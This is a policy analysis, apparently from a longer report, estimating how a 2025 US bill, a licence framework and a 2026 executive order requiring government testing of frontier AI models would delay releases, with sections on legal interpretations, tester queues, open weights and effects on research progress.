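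Starting early also doesn't help much if the reviewers have no deadline. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before June 26 and expected it might have to stagger the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI did not expect officials to approve each customer. The wider release still came 13 days after June 26.

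A small overrun can also delay a release by more than the formula gives. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* points out that companies plan launches months ahead and coordinate them with other products and with customers. A developer that misses its date by two days may therefore not get another suitable one that week.

### The framework's licence

Under reading A (registration), the developer files its information before the launch, so the release is delayed only if the developer fails to file.

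Under reading B (a licence for the company), almost all the delay comes in the first months of the law, because a company that has its licence can release one model after another. If existing developers may continue operating until they are licensed, there is no delay. If they may not, a finished model due for release on the law's first day would be delayed by 455 days, based on the dates assumed in the training example.

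Reading B could still lengthen the company's own testing. The licence depends on maintaining a pre-deployment testing program, and an auditor might well object to a program that gives outside testers three business days. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) is appropriate for most systemic risks. If the oversight body had adopted that as its minimum, Opus 4.6 would have come out 16 days later and GPT-5.5 seven days later, while GPT-5 would have met the standard exactly, all without any official reviewing the models.

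Reading C (approval of each model) would lead to the delays in the table, but the framework sets no time limit, so the 90-day column is an assumption borrowed from another bill. Officials could also refuse approval, so *m* would last until the developer satisfied them. Under this reading, the framework would probably have delayed most frontier releases since 2025. It is the only one of the three readings under which officials could have kept a particular model off the market permanently.

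### Three meanings of "participate"

How long a developer would wait under the 2025 bill depends mainly on what it means to "participate" in the testing program.

On the lightest interpretation, a developer participates by enrolling and answering requests. An established company could enroll long before its next model was ready, so enrolling would not delay the launch. But if the Secretary asked for the model's training data just before release and the company needed five days to deliver it, the release would be five days late. Although the bill gives officials no veto, they could hold a model back for a few weeks by sending one request after another, as long as each was "necessary to carry out the program".

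A stricter interpretation would require the developer to complete the department's tests. The delay would then range from nothing to a few weeks, as in the table, if the tests take 13 to 30 days and start promptly. The Senate text offers some support for this interpretation, because "participating entities" are to receive a report "based on testing outcomes", which implies that participants get tested. But it doesn't settle whether the tests have to be finished before release. In ordinary English, a developer whose model is halfway through the tests is participating, and could argue that it is free to release.

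Under the strictest interpretation, the developer has to wait for the formal report. The bill sets no deadline for that report, so the wait has no upper limit. The American and British institutes' 2024 reports suggest how long it would likely be. If release had depended on their publication, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have come out about four weeks later and o1 13 days later. A classified report for the developer alone might be quicker to write, or officials might be slow to issue it.

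This last interpretation is the weakest legally. The program must provide the report, so the department, not the developer, would be at fault if it were late. The sponsors' promise of guaranteed testing fits the second interpretation best, but a company that wanted to release early would have a respectable argument for the first.

Whichever interpretation applies, a limited preview would require compliance just as a full launch would, because the bill counts providing access outside the developer's custody as deployment. This would include showing a model to 20 customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Read literally, the definition might even cover giving a model to METR or SecureBio for testing. A developer could argue that a test version is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and a court would probably agree. If it did not, outside testing could no longer run alongside the government's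 review, and the total wait would be longer.

### Who decides, and why a company might wait anyway

The bill doesn't say who decides whether a developer has complied. The Secretary would presumably form an opinion first, but if the developer disagreed, the government would normally have to go to court to collect the fine. A judge would then interpret "participate" months or years after the release. A company could release its model under the least demanding interpretation and later learn that it owed at least $1 million for every day since the release.

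Many companies would prefer to have a letter from the department before releasing a model. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026 even though no statute required it to, and a statute with a fine would be harder to ignore. A small developer with few lawyers would be even more tempted to wait.

Europe provides the best evidence of how companies behave when the law is unclear. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organization GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7 percent. The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law. Companies were unsure how old rules applied to a new product, and European regulators enforced those rules aggressively. As the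 study describes them, these laws did not require anyone to approve a model before launch.

Such delays became rarer, and no publicly released model had one in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that clearer guidance from regulators may be one reason. A page of guidance from the Energy Department on what "participate" means might likewise remove much of the waiting that companies would choose to do. The comparison is imperfect because the four companies could skip Europe and still sell at home. Under the 2025 bill, waiting would keep them out of their largest market, so they would have more reason to take the legal risk.

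### The first 90 days

Because section 4 has no starting date of its own, a strict reading would bar every covered release until the program opened. Suppose the bill had become law on April 1, 2026 and the department had opened the program on June 30, the last day allowed. Assuming that these models were above the compute threshold, the delays before any testing began would have been:

| Model | Actual release | Delay |
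|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 75 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | 68 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 33 days |
| Fable 5 | June 9 | 21 days |

On the more lenient reading, a developer can't fail to participate in a program that doesn't exist yet, and it complies in the meantime by answering the Secretary's requests. This reading seems more sensible, and it adds no delay. The strict reading would have produced a longer hold than either of those in the summer of 2026, solely because the text lacks a date.

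### Queues

All these estimates assume that testers are available when a model arrives. Epoch AI's list of releases includes a dozen models from American companies between April and June 2026. At least one, Google's small Gemma 4 31B, was almost certainly below the bill's threshold, and nobody outside the companies knows whether several of the others reached it.

In an invented example, eight covered models arrive each quarter and each occupies a team of testers for 30 days. Three teams could just about keep up. Two teams would finish about 24 reviews a year while 32 models arrived, leaving a backlog of eight at the end of the first year. Two teams complete a review every 15 days on average, so the backlog would take them 8 × 15 = 120 days to work through. If a developer then submitted its model four weeks before launch, most of its delay would come from reviews of other companies' models.

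Releases also come in clusters. On July 8 and 9, 2026, xAI released Grok 4.5, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes. The bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", so each size would probably count as a separate system. Any covered models already on the market would also join the queue on the program's first day.

The testers would have no new money, and CAISI, their most likely source of staff, is also short of funds. CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million, and the think tank IFP estimated that it needed at least $84 million a year for the work the administration had assigned it. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. More funding would not solve every staffing problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House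 science adviser, told a House hearing that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop). CAISI has had trouble keeping even its leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days.

Updates could make the queue much longer. Developers revise models after release, and a revised version of an advanced system is still above the threshold. If every revision needed its own tests, even a repair might have to wait. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, makes a similar point about the 2026 order. If the next release fixes a known security flaw, a 30-day hold leaves customers with the flaw for another month. A developer could avoid the wait when the repair is a separate classifier, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, because adding it doesn't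 change the model.

The department could keep the queue short by testing only models that seemed much more capable than their predecessors. Nothing in the bill prevents this, because the program only has to offer tests, and a developer that had volunteered a model would probably not be at fault if the department declined to test it. A licence under reading C would be less flexible, because no model could be approved without being examined.

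### Weights that anyone can download

A delay matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterward. Examining such a model a week after release would be nearly useless. Yet under the least demanding interpretation of "participate", a developer could enroll, answer the department's questions and publish the weights before any tests had begun.

The case for a compulsory wait is therefore much stronger for open weights than for a paid service. A law could set a minimum wait of, say, 30 days for open publication and a shorter one for closed models. Neither proposal makes this distinction, and the voluntary American framework of August 2026 gets it backwards by covering only closed models.

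Delaying American developers would do little about model weights published elsewhere. Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and the leading open models are Chinese. If their developers work independently, a 30-day hold on a closed American model would not change when the public can download an equally capable one. If they learn partly from the American model's outputs, the hold would delay them too. The resulting delay is probably somewhere between zero and 30 days.

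### Would later releases slow progress?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI reported in September 2026. At that rate, 30 days of progress is worth:

14 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.2 points

A 13-day delay corresponds to 0.5 points and a 90-day delay to 3.5 points. The effect of a 30-day delay is too small to detect in one model's score, since the 90 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.5 is five points wide.

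The best models in existence would be 1.2 points worse only if training also waited. If training continued, the public would be using models from 30 days earlier. A 30-day wait before every training run would have a larger effect, lowering the rate from 14 to 12 points a year if generations otherwise took 180 days. But neither the 2025 bill nor a licence limited to release would require that wait, and companies can do a lot of research while a model is on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked.

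Delay might still slow research by reducing revenue. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so "every week of delay" shortens that period. If an open model of similar ability appears after four months, a 30-day hold takes up a quarter of that time. A company that earns less from one model can buy fewer chips for the next, so the loss compounds over successive models.

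The argument is strongest when a review delays one company and not its rivals. If every American developer waits 30 days, the window moves later but doesn't get much shorter, unless foreign competitors are close behind. A single hold also doesn't seem to do lasting financial damage. Anthropic raised $81 billion five months after Fable 5 went offline for 19 days. Long queues could do more harm. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 49 days after GPT-5.4, so a model that waited 120 days could be out of date before anyone bought it.

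Developers also train on feedback from users. OpenAI, for instance, used comments from ChatGPT users to improve GPT-4. A hold postpones feedback on the new model, although people keep using and criticizing the old one. This loss seems modest for a delay of a few weeks.

On the other hand, time before release lets people find and fix faults. Altman said that OpenAI made many changes to GPT-5.6 while talking to the government. More time would also have allowed tests that nobody carried out. Apollo declined to formally assess Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. Deception is one of the main things the 2025 bill would test for, and two weeks is evidently too short to study it properly.

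More computing power can speed up some of this work. OpenAI spent the equivalent of 700,000 hours on A100 chips searching automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The 25,000 A100s on which it reportedly trained GPT-4 could do that in 28 hours. More chips wouldn't speed up testing by human attackers or negotiations with officials.

Delay can also give defenders of computer systems time to close security holes before attackers get a model that finds them. But the defenders need the model, or at least its findings, during the delay. The June 2026 executive order allows this by letting trusted partners use a model before the public can. Under the 2025 bill, a hospital's security staff would have to wait, like everyone else, until the developer complied.
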